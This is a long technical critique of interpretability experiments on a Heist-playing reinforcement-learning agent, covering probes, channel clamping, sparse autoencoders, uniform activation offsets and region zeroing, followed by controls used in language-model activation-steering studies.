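One possible explanation is that the 90% figures measure something else. A channel that classified every picture as "blue" would be right about every blue key, and one that classified every picture as "not blue" would be right in 75% of pictures if the four objects were equally common. The single channels may also detect whether an object is visible, while the whole-layer probe has to identify the current target. A red key is visible for most of a full level, long before the agent needs it.

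The training of the probes may also have failed, and the last row makes this more likely. According to the author, fc3 produces the final action probabilities, and this agent almost always gets to the gem. A linear probe should be able to read the direction of movement from the numbers that determine it, yet it scores 21.1%. The first and last layers would be worth probing again before anyone bases a theory on their results.

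If the conv1a detectors are real, the claim about shared channels would apply only to later layers. The first layer would have specific channels, probably for colours, since its filters in Hilton and colleagues' design cover only 7 × 7 pixels. The table doesn't show what happens in between, because it has no row for conv2b, the layer where the CoinRun network's object features were concentrated.

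### Setting one channel at one position

The comparisons above concern the activations that objects cause. The author also tested whether changing a channel's level changes which object the agent pursues. The maze was a fork with one of the four objects at the end of each arm. The author clamped one channel at a single position of its map, tried a series of values, and recorded where the agent went.

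In conv4a, many channels could each send the agent to different objects, depending on the range the channel's value fell in. This looks like what a level code would produce, since only that value changes.

But the author acknowledges that most of the successful values were higher than 99.9% of the channel's normal activations. Most of the effects needed values well above that threshold, where the network may respond in ways that don't occur during the game. Crossing the threshold isn't extreme by itself. If the percentile counts every position separately, an 8 × 8 map has 64 chances to exceed it, so a channel would do so somewhere in roughly one picture out of 16.

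Separate ranges for separate objects can arise at such values without any code for identity. Each unit in the next layer adds the clamped value, times some weight, to everything else it receives, and its rectifier switches on or off at some point as the value rises. Different units switch at different points. Say the clamped value is v, and the agent goes for the object with the highest of these scores:

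- blue key: 5
- green key: relu(v − 10)
- red key: 2 × relu(v − 30)

The agent heads for the blue key while v is below 15, for the green key between 15 and 50, and for the red key above 50. But if v never exceeds 8 in ordinary play, the channel has no influence on the agent's choice there. Repeating the sweep on an untrained network, or with a random mixture of channels instead of a single channel, would show how often such ranges appear by chance.

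It is also unclear whether the edits select an object or a place. Each arm has its own object, so an agent drawn towards the left arm will reach whatever object is there. The cheese agent went wherever its cheese channels were high, and the Heist study likewise illustrates the method with an agent that moves towards the clamped position. Swapping the objects between the arms while keeping the value and position the same would test this. If the level specifies an object, the agent should follow that object to its new arm.

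The existing parallel rollouts allow a gentler experiment. They provide pairs of pictures that differ only in the object, so one could copy the shared channels from the gem picture into the network's run on the key picture. The cheese-agent experiments copied channels between mazes in a similar way, but the walls and the agent's position did not match exactly. If the copied levels specify the target, they should pull the agent from one object to the other in a maze that contains both. The network produces each copied value for some picture, but combining these values with the remaining channels could still create an unnatural mixture.

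### Whether the autoencoder rules out overlapping directions

The author used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to test whether the different levels are only by-products of object directions that overlap in the same channels. An SAE that separated these directions should have separate latents for each key colour.

The author trained five SAEs on conv3a and five on conv4a. Each SAE processes every position of the map separately and has four times as many latents as the layer has channels (128 latents for 32 channels). The SAEs reproduced the layers almost perfectly. When the author replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the agent kept 99.6% of its performance for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. (The extra 2% is presumably chance.) Like the channels, the latents differed in level between stages of the game. The author then repeated the clamping experiment on latents instead of channels.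 The 37 most successful latents from conv4a could each send the agent to several objects, again at different values. The author concluded that the sharing is a property of the network and not a result of polysemantic channels.

A channel that responds to four different objects is polysemantic by the usual definition, unless it represents only one property on which they differ, such as priority. So the conclusion has to mean that the shared channels contain no hidden, separate directions for each object. One reason to believe this is that superposition helps when there are more features than channels, and 32 channels are easily enough for four objects to have one each, although walls, corridors, locks and the agent have to be represented too.

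The near-perfect reproduction is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because an SAE with this many latents can copy its input. Any number x equals relu(x) − relu(−x), so two latents per channel, one for positive values and one for negative, reproduce the layer exactly. That takes 64 of the 128 latents. Such an SAE would recover 100% of the agent's performance and explain 100% of the variance, and its latents would behave just like the channels, which is what the author observed.

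The training penalty is supposed to prevent this. If each latent's direction has length one, an SAE of this kind minimises its reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of its latents' values. When two channels are both at 3 for some object, copying them uses two latents at 3, for a penalty of 6λ. A single latent along the diagonal reproduces the same activations for a penalty of 4.24λ. The penalty therefore favours a latent for the object, but by only 1.76λ. If λ is very small, the SAE gains almost nothing by moving away from a copy, and an SAE that explains nearly all of the variance may well have been trained with a very small λ.

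The post doesn't report λ or how many latents are active at a typical position. An SAE that only copied the channels would have up to 32 active at once, one for each nonzero channel. If the real number is near 32, the SAEs provide almost no evidence about hidden directions. An average of three or four would make the absence of object latents much more convincing.

The clamping experiment could miss object latents even in a sparse SAE. A latent that is active only for gems in ordinary play might still send the agent to a key when clamped far above its normal range, for the reasons given above for channels. Recording the latents during the parallel rollouts would avoid this problem by showing which latents respond to which object at natural values. Some object information could also be impossible for any SAE of this design to isolate. If the network encodes the difference between a key and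 a gem as a pattern spread over several neighbouring positions, an SAE that processes one position at a time will capture only fragments of it.

SAEs have given clearer results in other maze-solving networks. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes and looked for their internal representation of the maze both with SAEs and by analysing attention patterns. The two methods agreed. The Heist SAE result has not been checked with a second method. A negative result needs that check even more, because an SAE that can't detect object directions will find none even if they exist.

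Researchers could test whether SAEs can find hidden directions by hiding known ones. If conv1a has separate detectors for blue keys, red keys and gems, they could mix its channels with a random rotation, so that every new channel responds to every object, and train an SAE on the result. If the SAE recovered the original detectors, the failure to find any in conv4a would be stronger evidence that none exist there. Measuring recovered task performance can't replace this test, because an SAE that only copied its input would recover all of the performance.

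## The Heist agent: adding one number to a whole layer

If the Heist agent distinguishes its four objects by how active the shared channels are, raising or lowering those channels should change which object it pursues. The author tested this by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In the best case, this sent the agent to an object other than its usual first choice in 94% of trials.

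In the post's opening summary, the author describes adding a number "across a channel", but according to the description of the method, every neuron in every channel of the chosen layer goes up or down by the same amount. The results below are therefore for whole layers.

### The sweep and its results

The maze was a cross with one object in each of its four arms. It had no locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. The author shuffled the objects among the arms between trials. Without an offset, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. It had learned the order blue, green, red, gem in levels where locks enforced it, and it mostly kept to that order in this maze.

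The author then tried a range of offsets in each convolutional layer. The table lists the best results the post gives for each object.

| Layer | Offset | Object | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv4a | Not given | Gem | 3% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
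| conv1a | Not given | Gem | 50% |

The author also redirected the agent to the green key by adding an offset to conv2a. The author reports that offsets work in all the convolutional layers, but the post has no figures for conv2b or conv3a.

Shuffling the objects makes this experiment better than the one that clamped a single position. If an offset only sent the agent into the left arm, the agent would reach each object in about a quarter of the trials, so it could not reach one of them in 94%. The offset must therefore affect the choice between objects. The 12.2% for the gem in conv2a is less convincing, because an agent that picked arms at random would reach the gem about twice as often. Each figure is also the highest of several noisy percentages from a sweep, so it is probably too high. New trials at the same offsets would correct for this.

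The agent failed to collect anything more often at extreme offsets, although the author describes overall collection as "fairly high" and concludes that the agent could still navigate. The post's text doesn't give the failure rate, but its other percentages limit what the rate could be. At +4.8 in conv4a, the agent collected the green key in 94% of trials, so it failed to collect anything in at most 6%. At −5.8, it collected the red key in only 52%, and the other 48% could include many failures. The agent clearly navigated well at +4.8, but it may not have at −5.8.

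According to the author, ordinary steering vectors were "vastly less effective", including vectors towards or away from a particular object like those in the cheese experiments. *Searching for Goals*, the Craftax project described earlier, also had no success steering along probe directions. But the post gives no numbers for the failed attempts, and it is unclear whether those vectors were as large as the offsets. Conv4a has 32 channels with 64 positions each, so adding 4.8 everywhere adds a vector of length 4.8 × √2048, or about 217. A fair comparison would need steering vectors of similar length, including random ones.

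### An offset is also a steering vector

Adding c to each of a layer's n activations means adding the steering vector c(1, 1, ..., 1). This vector lies along a fixed direction, in which all components are equal, and has length |c|√n.

Adding the same number to every activation also changes the direction of the activation vector. Adding 3 to (2, 4) gives (5, 7), so the second channel goes from twice the first to 1.4 times the first. Doubling (2, 4) to (4, 8) would have kept the proportions. A positive offset can also shorten the vector: adding 2 to (−4, −3) gives (−2, −1), which is less than half as long. This matters in conv4a, where the plotted channels often have negative means. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether vector length selects the target. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant would test that more directly.

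A uniform offset is also an odd way to test the author's claim, which is about the signed level of each channel. Suppose one channel is 2 higher for the green key than for the blue key, and another is 1 lower. To make the blue key's activations match the green key's, one would add 2 to the first channel and subtract 1 from the second. A uniform offset changes both channels by the same amount, so it moves one of them the wrong way.

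The parallel rollouts contain the data for a better test. For each of the 32 channels in conv4a, one could subtract the mean level for the blue key from the mean level for the green key, then add the difference at every position of that channel's map, which would use 32 different numbers instead of one. If the channel levels select the target, this offset should work better than the uniform one and require a smaller change. If it worked much worse, the rest of the network probably doesn't use the measured levels to choose a target.

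### What the next layer receives

The effect of an offset on the next layer is easy to calculate if that layer is a convolution and nothing comes in between. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, write out a convolution as a sum. For one output channel, with filter weights U and input maps X, the output at position (α, β) is

u(α, β) = Σ U[j, k₁, k₂] × X[j, α + k₁, β + k₂]

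The sum runs over all input channels j and all positions (k₁, k₂) in the filter's patch. Replacing X with X + c gives

u(α, β) + c × Σ U[j, k₁, k₂]

So the output rises by the offset times the sum of the filter's weights. This increase is the same everywhere except near the border, where part of the filter lies over padding that the offset doesn't change. A 5 × 5 filter on a 32 × 32 map extends past the edge at 240 of the 1,024 positions. At the other positions, the offset is equivalent to a change in the output channel's bias.

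Changing the bias gives the network no information about which objects are in the maze or where they are, so it can only change how the network responds to the picture. This may be why the agent can still find its way.

The calculation also shows that the switch from blue to green depends on a non-linear step. If everything after the offset were linear, the offset would add the same amounts to the scores for "up", "down", "left" and "right" in every maze. It could make the agent favour one arm, but not one object, because the objects change arms between trials.

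The rectifier is the most obvious non-linear step. In an example with two channels, a unit in the next layer scores each key as channel 1 plus twice channel 2, and the agent goes to the key with the higher score. The activations are (4, 4) at the blue key's position and (8, 0) at the green key's.

| Offset | Activations at blue key | Activations at green key | Scores without rectifier (blue, green) | Scores with rectifier (blue, green) |
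|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 4) | (8, 0) | 12, 8 | 12, 8 |
| +3 | (7, 7) | (11, 3) | 21, 17 | 21, 17 |
| −3 | (1, 1) | (5, −3) | 3, −1 | 3, 5 |

Without a rectifier, both scores change by three times the offset, so the blue key always scores 4 higher than the green key. With a rectifier, an offset of −3 makes the green key score higher. The rectifier keeps the green key's second channel at zero instead of letting it fall to −3, so the green key's score drops less than the blue key's.

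In this example, the mean level across the two channels is 4 for both keys, but the direction of their activations differs. A uniform offset still redirects the agent, so the success of such an offset in Heist isn't enough to show that level, rather than direction, identifies the object.

How closely this matches the Heist network depends on where the author added the offset. If the author added it before the rectifier, where they probably read the activations, it was equivalent to adding c to each of the layer's own biases, including at the border. It would also have changed which units were on.

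Pooling further complicates the bias calculation. The Heist network follows the design in *Understanding RL Vision*, which uses L2 pooling. This takes the square root of the sum of squares in each 2 × 2 block (some versions average the squares instead). Blocks of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both pool to 4, but after adding 1 to every value, the first pools to about 5.3 and the second to 6. Only conv2a feeds the next convolution without pooling in between, so the simple bias calculation fits that layer best.

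Researchers could avoid the on-off behaviour of the rectifier by using a different kind of network. Oozeer and colleagues replaced each rectified convolution with the product of two convolutions, u × v, and trained agents of this kind on Heist and three other Procgen games. They performed about as well as ordinary ones. If the weights of the two filters sum to S and T, an offset of c changes the product away from the border to

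uv + c(Tu + Sv) + c²ST

Researchers could use this to calculate, layer by layer, how an offset changes the agent's preferences. Oozeer helped with an early version of the Heist study, so someone may already have suitable agents to test this on.

### Whether the objects come in order

If level identifies the object, we should be able to predict which object the agent will pursue at each offset. Suppose a layer's level is −4 when the target is the blue key, −3 for the green key, −2 for the red key and −1 for the gem. When the target is the blue key, an offset of +1 should send the agent to the green key, +2 to the red key and +3 to the gem. A negative offset would put the level below every object's, so the agent should either keep heading for the blue key or have its behaviour disrupted altogether.

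The conv4a results don't follow this pattern, because the order from negative to positive offsets is red, blue, green. The conv2a results fit better, with blue at zero, red at +0.30 and gem at +0.40. The post doesn't say where the green key peaks in conv2a, which would have to be between zero and +0.30 for all four objects to be in the expected order.

The red key needs a negative offset in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a. This counts against the idea that a higher level always means a later object, but it doesn't rule out a level code within each layer, because the weights between layers can reverse the sign. A 5 × 5 filter over 32 channels has 800 weights. If they average −0.02, they sum to −16, and an offset of +0.30 lowers the filter's output by 4.8 (ignoring the rectifier and the border). This amplification would also explain why much smaller offsets are enough in conv2a.

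The order within conv4a is harder to explain away. The layer could in principle use a code in which red is lowest, blue is in the middle and green is highest. If so, the four curves in the parallel rollouts should appear in that order in most of the channels that matter, since the offset moves every channel the same way. If the order differs between channels, they share no single scale along which a uniform offset could move them.

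The same curves could be used to predict how large an offset should be. If the relevant channels are about 1 higher for the green key than for the blue key, an offset of about +1 should be enough to switch the target, and needing +4.8 would be surprising. The author says it is hard to predict which values will steer the agent to which object. This is only weak evidence against a simple level code, because the post doesn't report an attempt to predict the values from the measured levels.

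### Imitating a later stage of the game

The author proposes that a positive offset imitates a later stage of the game. Many channels have strongly negative means at the start of a level, and those means rise each time the agent collects something. Raising them artificially should therefore make the network respond as if the agent already had the blue key, and send the agent to the green key.

The size of the successful offset in conv4a fits this reasonably well. In channel 18, the post's example, the mean rises from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. The target changes three times in a full level, so if each change contributed equally, it would raise the mean by about 3.9. An offset of +4.8 is a little more than one such step. By the same reasoning, though, the red key should become the target at about +8 and the gem at about +12. The post reports neither, and the gem never exceeded 3% in this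 layer.

Channel 18 may also change more than most. For a channel whose mean stays between −1 and 1 in ordinary play, +4.8 would be far off-distribution. To see how closely a uniform offset resembles real progress, one could record the layer's activations just before and just after the agent collects the blue key, and subtract. If d₁, ..., dₙ are the differences, then the share of the squared length of this change that lies along the uniform direction is

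(Σdᵢ)² / (n × Σdᵢ²)

The share is 1 for differences of (4, 4, 4, 4), so a uniform offset could reproduce the change exactly. It is 0.5 for (8, 8, 0, 0) and 0 for (8, −8, 0, 0). A share near 0 in conv4a would make it hard to believe that the offset works by imitating progress.

The author doesn't claim to understand the red key result. A negative offset should imitate a stage even earlier than the start, when the blue key would still come first. The author suggests a possible "wraparound effect", but doesn't say what would produce it. A more mundane possibility is that lowering every activation turns off many units, and the few still active happen to steer the agent toward the red key.

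The red key is harder to reach than the green one. The author's explanation is that red is always the last key, so training gave the agent the strongest bias against taking it first. However, an offset in conv1a sent the agent to the gem in half the trials, even though the gem comes after all the keys. The author suggests that interventions this early in the network can bypass the learned order because the network has not yet combined its information about the possible targets.

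A simpler explanation for the gem result is that the offset stops the network from detecting the keys. In Heist levels without keys, the agent goes straight to the gem. Since only the gem has a shape of its own, a disturbance in the first layer might well affect the keys more than the gem. The green key result in conv4a has a similar explanation. An agent that can't detect the blue key would go for the next object in its usual order, the green key.

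Editing the weights of a network of this design can make it blind to one kind of object. *Understanding RL Vision* edited the weights after layer 2b so that the next layer ignored the direction for buzzsaws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while failures from enemies moving left stayed at 0.16%. The researchers tested each version on 10,000 levels and counted failures by cause, which showed that the edit was specific. A full count of what the Heist agent collected at each offset, including the times it collected nothing, would help show whether its edit was specific too.

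One experiment could test whether the offset only hides the blue key from the agent or makes the agent act as if it had moved on by one stage. With the blue key removed from the cross maze, the agent's normal first choice would be the green key. Adding the same +4.8 to conv4a should then send the agent to the red key if the offset moves it on by one stage, but the agent should still go to the green key if the offset only hides the blue one.

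The author cautions that the offsets push the network into unusual states, so even a reliable change in behaviour may not come from the pathway the network normally uses to select a target. In the author's activation maps, collecting an object in ordinary play mainly changes the region around that object, where strongly negative values rise to nearly zero. A uniform offset instead raises the whole map by the same amount, including the regions around objects the agent has yet to collect.

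## The Heist agent: setting regions of the activation map to zero

Editing single regions of the activation map, instead of whole layers, steered the agent more reliably than any offset. But these edits controlled where the agent went, regardless of which object was there.

### How a region's area changes the channel mean

The author's activation maps motivated the experiment. In conv4a, strongly negative values track the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they disappear around collected objects. The author calls this mechanism spatial gating.

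The mean of channel 18, which goes from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode, could rise because the negative values get weaker or because there are fewer of them. Take a map with only eight positions, where the top row is a corridor:

| | Start | Right half of corridor cleared | Every value halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −8, −8, −8, −8 | −8, −8, 0, 0 | −4, −4, −4, −4 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
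| Mean | −4 | −2 | −2 |

The author's maps mostly show the kind of change in the middle column. A change in area alone could account for nearly all of the rise in channel 18. If an 8 × 8 map had 40 positions at −20 and later only three, with zero everywhere else, its mean would rise from −12.5 to −0.9.

This suggests another explanation for the separate curves in the parallel rollouts. In ordinary levels, a blue key usually means most of the maze is still ahead, while a gem with no keys in sight means the agent has nearly finished. A network that had learned this might mark a wide area around a blue key and a small one around a gem, with the same value at the object itself. The channel mean would then measure how much of the maze the agent still has to visit.

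### Clearing three arms of the cross maze

In the post's cross maze example, the unedited agent heads for the blue key. When the author clamped the activations in the left, right and bottom arms to zero, the agent went to the green key in the remaining arm instead. The picture and the walls were unchanged, so the agent could still have entered any arm. It went to the unclamped region in 100% of these tests.

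The post doesn't give the number of tests. If all n tests succeed, the 95% lower confidence limit on the true success rate is 0.05^(1/n), which is 86% for 20 tests and 97% for 100. Both are far above the 25% expected from an agent that picks arms at random.

As a control, the author shuffled the objects among the arms. The agent avoided a clamped arm whatever object was in it, which the author calls repulsion. In the clamping example, the agent went to the green key only because the key was in the one unclamped arm. By contrast, offset steering with +4.8 in conv4a sent the agent to the green key whichever arm it was in.

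The author considers this the strongest causal evidence that activation magnitude matters, because zero is a normal activation value, whereas most of the successful single-position edits needed abnormally high values. It is good evidence that the agent uses the activations in an arm to decide whether to go there. But it doesn't support the claim that their magnitude identifies the object, because the object made no difference in the control. An agent whose channels encoded only location, like the cheese channels with their sign reversed, would behave the same way.

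Spatial gating also doesn't explain how the agent chooses between arms. All four arms of the cross maze contain an object, so all four should have strongly negative regions at the start, yet the agent takes the blue key first in 93% of trials. Activation level could still determine the order if the blue key's region were the most negative. A simple first test would be to clamp only the blue key's arm. If the agent then chose the green key over the other two objects, the information about their order would still be intact, and researchers could look for it in the three unclamped arms.

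### The set of 13 channels

Clamping 13 of the 32 channels was enough for 100% repulsion in any arm. The author found this set by backward elimination, which starts with every channel and drops them one at a time as long as the result holds. Removing one more channel lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

The size of that effect depends on how many arms the author clamped. If it was one arm, chosen at random, an unedited agent that always goes for its preferred object would avoid that arm in 75% of trials anyway, because the object is usually elsewhere. A fall from 100% to 75% would mean that the edit had stopped working. If it was three arms, an unedited agent would choose the open one in only 25% of trials, so a success rate of 75% would mean that most of the effect remained.

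Backward elimination finds a set that can't lose any single channel, but this may not be the smallest set that works. If channel A is enough alone, and B and C are enough together, a search that drops A first will end with B and C. So the other 19 channels may carry the same signal. The author also found that the details of individual channels change between saved versions of the network, although spatial gating persists, so the list of 13 may apply to only one version.

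Those 19 channels keep their natural activations inside the clamped arm, so they may still encode the object's identity there. A linear probe trained on them could test this. High accuracy would suggest that the agent has information about the object but doesn't act on it without a signal that the place is worth visiting.

### Suppressing a goal or marking a place

The post gives two explanations of the negative values that are hard to reconcile. The first is that they suppress future goals, and the suppression lifts as the agent completes each goal. The second is that they mark regions as worth visiting, and the agent avoids a clamped arm because clamping removes the mark. If the negative values suppressed a goal, setting them to zero should release it and make the agent more likely to enter the arm.

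The timing also counts against suppression. According to the author, activation around an object rises when the agent collects that object, so it must stay strongly negative while the agent is heading there. Under suppression, activation around the green key should rise earlier, when the agent collects the blue key and the green key stops being a future goal.

The idea of a mark fits both observations. A negative value can attract the agent if the next layer multiplies it by a negative weight. For example, −20 × −0.1 gives +2, and setting the −20 to zero removes the attraction. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found a similar arrangement in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The channel for plans to push a box down represents them with negative values, and the weights connecting it to another channel are also negative.

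The rectifier is a more serious problem for either description. If the Heist network has a rectifier after conv4a and the author clamped the activations before it, changing −20 to 0 had no effect on the rest of the network. The clamp must then have worked by removing positive activations from the same arms, and the negative regions would be a by-product. But if the network pooled the signed values before any rectifier, a block of four values at −20 would pool to 40, because pooling squares them, and clamping would remove a strong signal. Researchers could test which activations matter by setting only the negative ones in an arm to zero, then only the positive ones.

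### Whether zero is normal for a whole arm

Zero can be normal for each activation in a region without being normal for all of them at once. If two channels always have the values (−20, 0) or (0, −20) in ordinary play, (0, 0) never occurs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, cautions that zero is an arbitrary value and not inherently neutral. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that setting activations to zero usually takes a network off-distribution, unless its training included randomly dropping layers.

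Some evidence suggests that zero is less disruptive here. Channel 18 stops activating around a collected object, so in that channel, an arm clamped to zero resembles one whose object the agent has already collected. In *Understanding RL Vision*, the CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward was about its usual size when a whole hidden layer was set to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting parts of image classifiers to zero damaged them less than setting those parts to their average values. None of this shows that zero is a normal value for every clamped channel across a whole arm.

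Some channels presumably represent the walls and floor that remain in a finished arm, and clamping all 32 channels would erase this information. Clamping only 13 erases less but creates a different mismatch. The picture still contains a key, so the other 19 channels may represent an object where the clamped ones indicate that nothing is left. Grant and colleagues define hidden pathways (routes that become active only under intervention) relative to a context, so a pattern that is normal at the end of a level can still be abnormal at the start.

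Checking that each activation is within its normal range can't rule out such pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models, designed to be inactive on every benchmark prompt. This check became much less reliable when every unit in the pathway stayed within its own range. Interventions optimised to succeed were especially likely to use the planted pathways. In one task, the pathways were mainly responsible for 81–100% of one such method's successes. The Heist author also selected the 13 channels by how well clamping them worked, although choosing among 32 channels gives far less freedom than that method had.

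Even if the clamp works through the normal pathway, setting activations to zero could either remove information or supply false information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deleting information from "spoofing", which means supplying information that belongs to another input. Its example is a classifier that relies on one component to distinguish two inputs. Without the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, but with the other input's activations it gives the wrong label a probability of 100%. In Heist, zero might delete the network's information about an arm or falsely indicate that the agent has finished there. The consistent avoidance fits the false signal slightly better, because an agent with no information about an arm might sometimes try it.

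A comparison with an arm that is actually empty would be more informative. *Understanding RL Vision* made such a comparison for its buzzsaw edit. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Measured by the rise in failures, the edit had about 39% of the effect of true invisibility. For Heist, one could delete the object from one arm in the picture and check whether the agent's action probabilities match those from the clamped run. A close match would suggest that the network treats an arm with zero activations as finished.

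### A transplant that would isolate identity

To test whether activations identify an object, researchers must change only what is specific to the object and keep its location and the stage of the game fixed. They can do this by copying activations from one picture into the network as it processes another. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of replacement as probably the most principled, because the network itself produces every copied value and researchers can choose the source picture to control for confounding properties. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* used this method to isolate the cheese's location. The Heist version would keep the locations fixed and swap the objects.

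A test for object identity could use two pictures of the cross maze with the agent in the centre. The first would have a blue key in the left arm, a green key in the right arm and nothing in the other two. The second would swap the keys, leaving the walls, the number of objects left, the occupied arms and the display in the corner the same. The network would then run on the first picture, but with the conv4a activations in the two occupied arms replaced by those from the second. The agent would normally go left, to the blue key. If the copied activations identify the objects, it should now go right, where they indicate a blue key even though the picture has a green one. If they represent only places worth visiting, it should still go left.

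*Understanding RL Vision* removed the connections that let information skip layers. If the Heist network also lacks them, copying all of conv4a must reproduce the response to the second picture exactly. Researchers could then copy progressively less, first only the two arms and then only the 13 channels. This would also show whether some of the information about identity lies outside the arms.

If the agent switched targets, researchers could test whether a shared level or a combination of channels was responsible. They would place each of the four objects in the same arm in turn, record the channel levels, and find the line that best fits the four points. Let u be a vector of length one along this line, and let d be the difference between the green key's levels and the blue key's. The part of d along the line is (d · u)u, where d · u is the sum of the products of matching components. For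 example, if d = (3, 1) and u = (0.8, 0.6), then d · u is 3, so the part along the line is (2.4, 1.8) and the remainder is (0.6, −0.8). Researchers could test each part separately by adding it to the levels in the blue key's arm and subtracting it from those in the green key's.

The table lists where the agent should go under three simple hypotheses. In one of them, the next layer uses only those differences between channels that are unrelated to the shared level.

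| Change to the two arms | Activations represent only places | A shared level identifies objects | Other channel differences identify objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from a picture with the same keys but different wall colours | Left | Left | Left |
| Copy from the picture with the keys swapped | Left | Right | Right |
| Change only the part along the line | Left | Right | Left |
| Change only the remainder | Left | Left | Right |

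The first row measures how much the copying itself disturbs the agent. The last two rows use activations that the network may never produce, so they also need a control with changes of the same length in random directions. A switch in the third row but not the fourth would be much better evidence for the Heist author's claim than the clamping result, but the two keys would still differ in colour and in their place in the learned order.

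## Language-model steering: tests of what an added vector controls

A steering vector can make a network behave as intended without supplying the information the network normally uses. The Heist offset may be an example, because the agent would also go to the green key if the offset only hid the blue one. Two studies from 2026 examined this problem in language models, and their controls would also work on the Heist agent.

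### Vectors of equal size

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested function vectors, which are steering vectors meant to make a language model perform a particular task. If the task is translating English into Spanish, for example, the model reads ten examples, such as "dog" followed by "perro", and then a new English word. The researchers recorded the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. They kept only the heads that best restored correct answers in prompts with scrambled examples, where "dog" might be followed by "gato". They then computed the function vector from the average output of these heads over 45 correct prompts.

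They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations for a scrambled prompt, in one layer and just before the answer. They scored each edit by how much it favoured the correct answer over a wrong one:

M = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

E = (average rise in M from the edit) / (average rise in M from a reference edit)

The reference edit replaces the activations just before the answer with those from the correct prompt, in the chosen layer and every later one. It made the model prefer the correct answer on all 64 test prompts. The normalised effect E is 0 for an edit that doesn't help, 1 for one that helps as much as the reference edit, and negative for one that shifts the model towards the wrong answer.

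The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English into Spanish. For comparison, they added four other vectors of the same length as the function vector.

| Vector added | E in Qwen | E in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Change from the scrambled to the correct prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of that change over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
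| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own function vector clearly helped, so its direction mattered. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, and even a random vector had about a third of the past-tense vector's effect. Without these comparisons, the past-tense vector's success would have looked like evidence that it represents the past tense.

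The researchers tested one task and one layer per model, which they had chosen because steering worked well there. The results therefore don't show that Llama generally responds more selectively than Qwen.

The vector that produced Llama's selective response was clearly doing something other than restoring a natural activation at the point where it was added. The added vector was 26 times as long as the typical change between the scrambled and correct prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the natural length, E fell to 0.017 in Llama and 0.007 in Qwen. Copying the correct prompt's activation into the chosen layer alone also had almost no effect. The model may keep the relevant information at other words or in other layers.

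In another test, the researchers assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary output labels, 0 or 1, and then reversed the assignment. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. Then

S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2 and T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

S measures how far the vector favours whichever label is correct, and T how far it favours label 0 regardless. A vector that always adds 1 to the correct label has S = 1 and T = 0. The measured S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so neither model's vectors acted as a general signal for the correct answer. T was −1.094 in Qwen, which together with S means that the Qwen vectors favoured label 1 by an average of 1.41 when it was wrong and 0.78 when it was right. Confusion about the labels is unlikely to explain this, because the unedited Qwen followed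 the assignment 93.3% of the time.

Another edit in the study did change information the model used. The researchers trained a language model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each move. They then altered the model's internal representation of a written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only favoured one answer.

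### Reassigned answer letters

A steering vector built from multiple-choice questions may represent the meaning of an answer or only the letter that labels it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef.

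While building the vectors, the researchers labelled the answers A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They averaged the activations just before the answer for taboo scenarios and for expected ones, then subtracted the taboo average from the expected average. Adding the resulting vector should make the model favour "expected" over "taboo", but it might do so only by making the model favour the letter C over the letter A.

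The researchers then kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If, for example, A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that encodes the meaning should favour A over B, while one that encodes the old letters should still favour C over A. With the original letters, the average effect was 4.63 (measured as a difference in log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length). Under the five other assignments, the effect on the old letters remained between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the original meanings was smaller, ranging from −0.97 to 2.18.

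In the earlier test, A was always in the top row, so the vector's effect could have depended on the row rather than the letter. The researchers therefore varied the row order and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. In all four models, the effect depended more on the label's place in its series (C, Z or 3 for the third label) than on its row. The effect was also weaker with the new labels. In the Mistral model, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers, so much of it depended on the actual letters.

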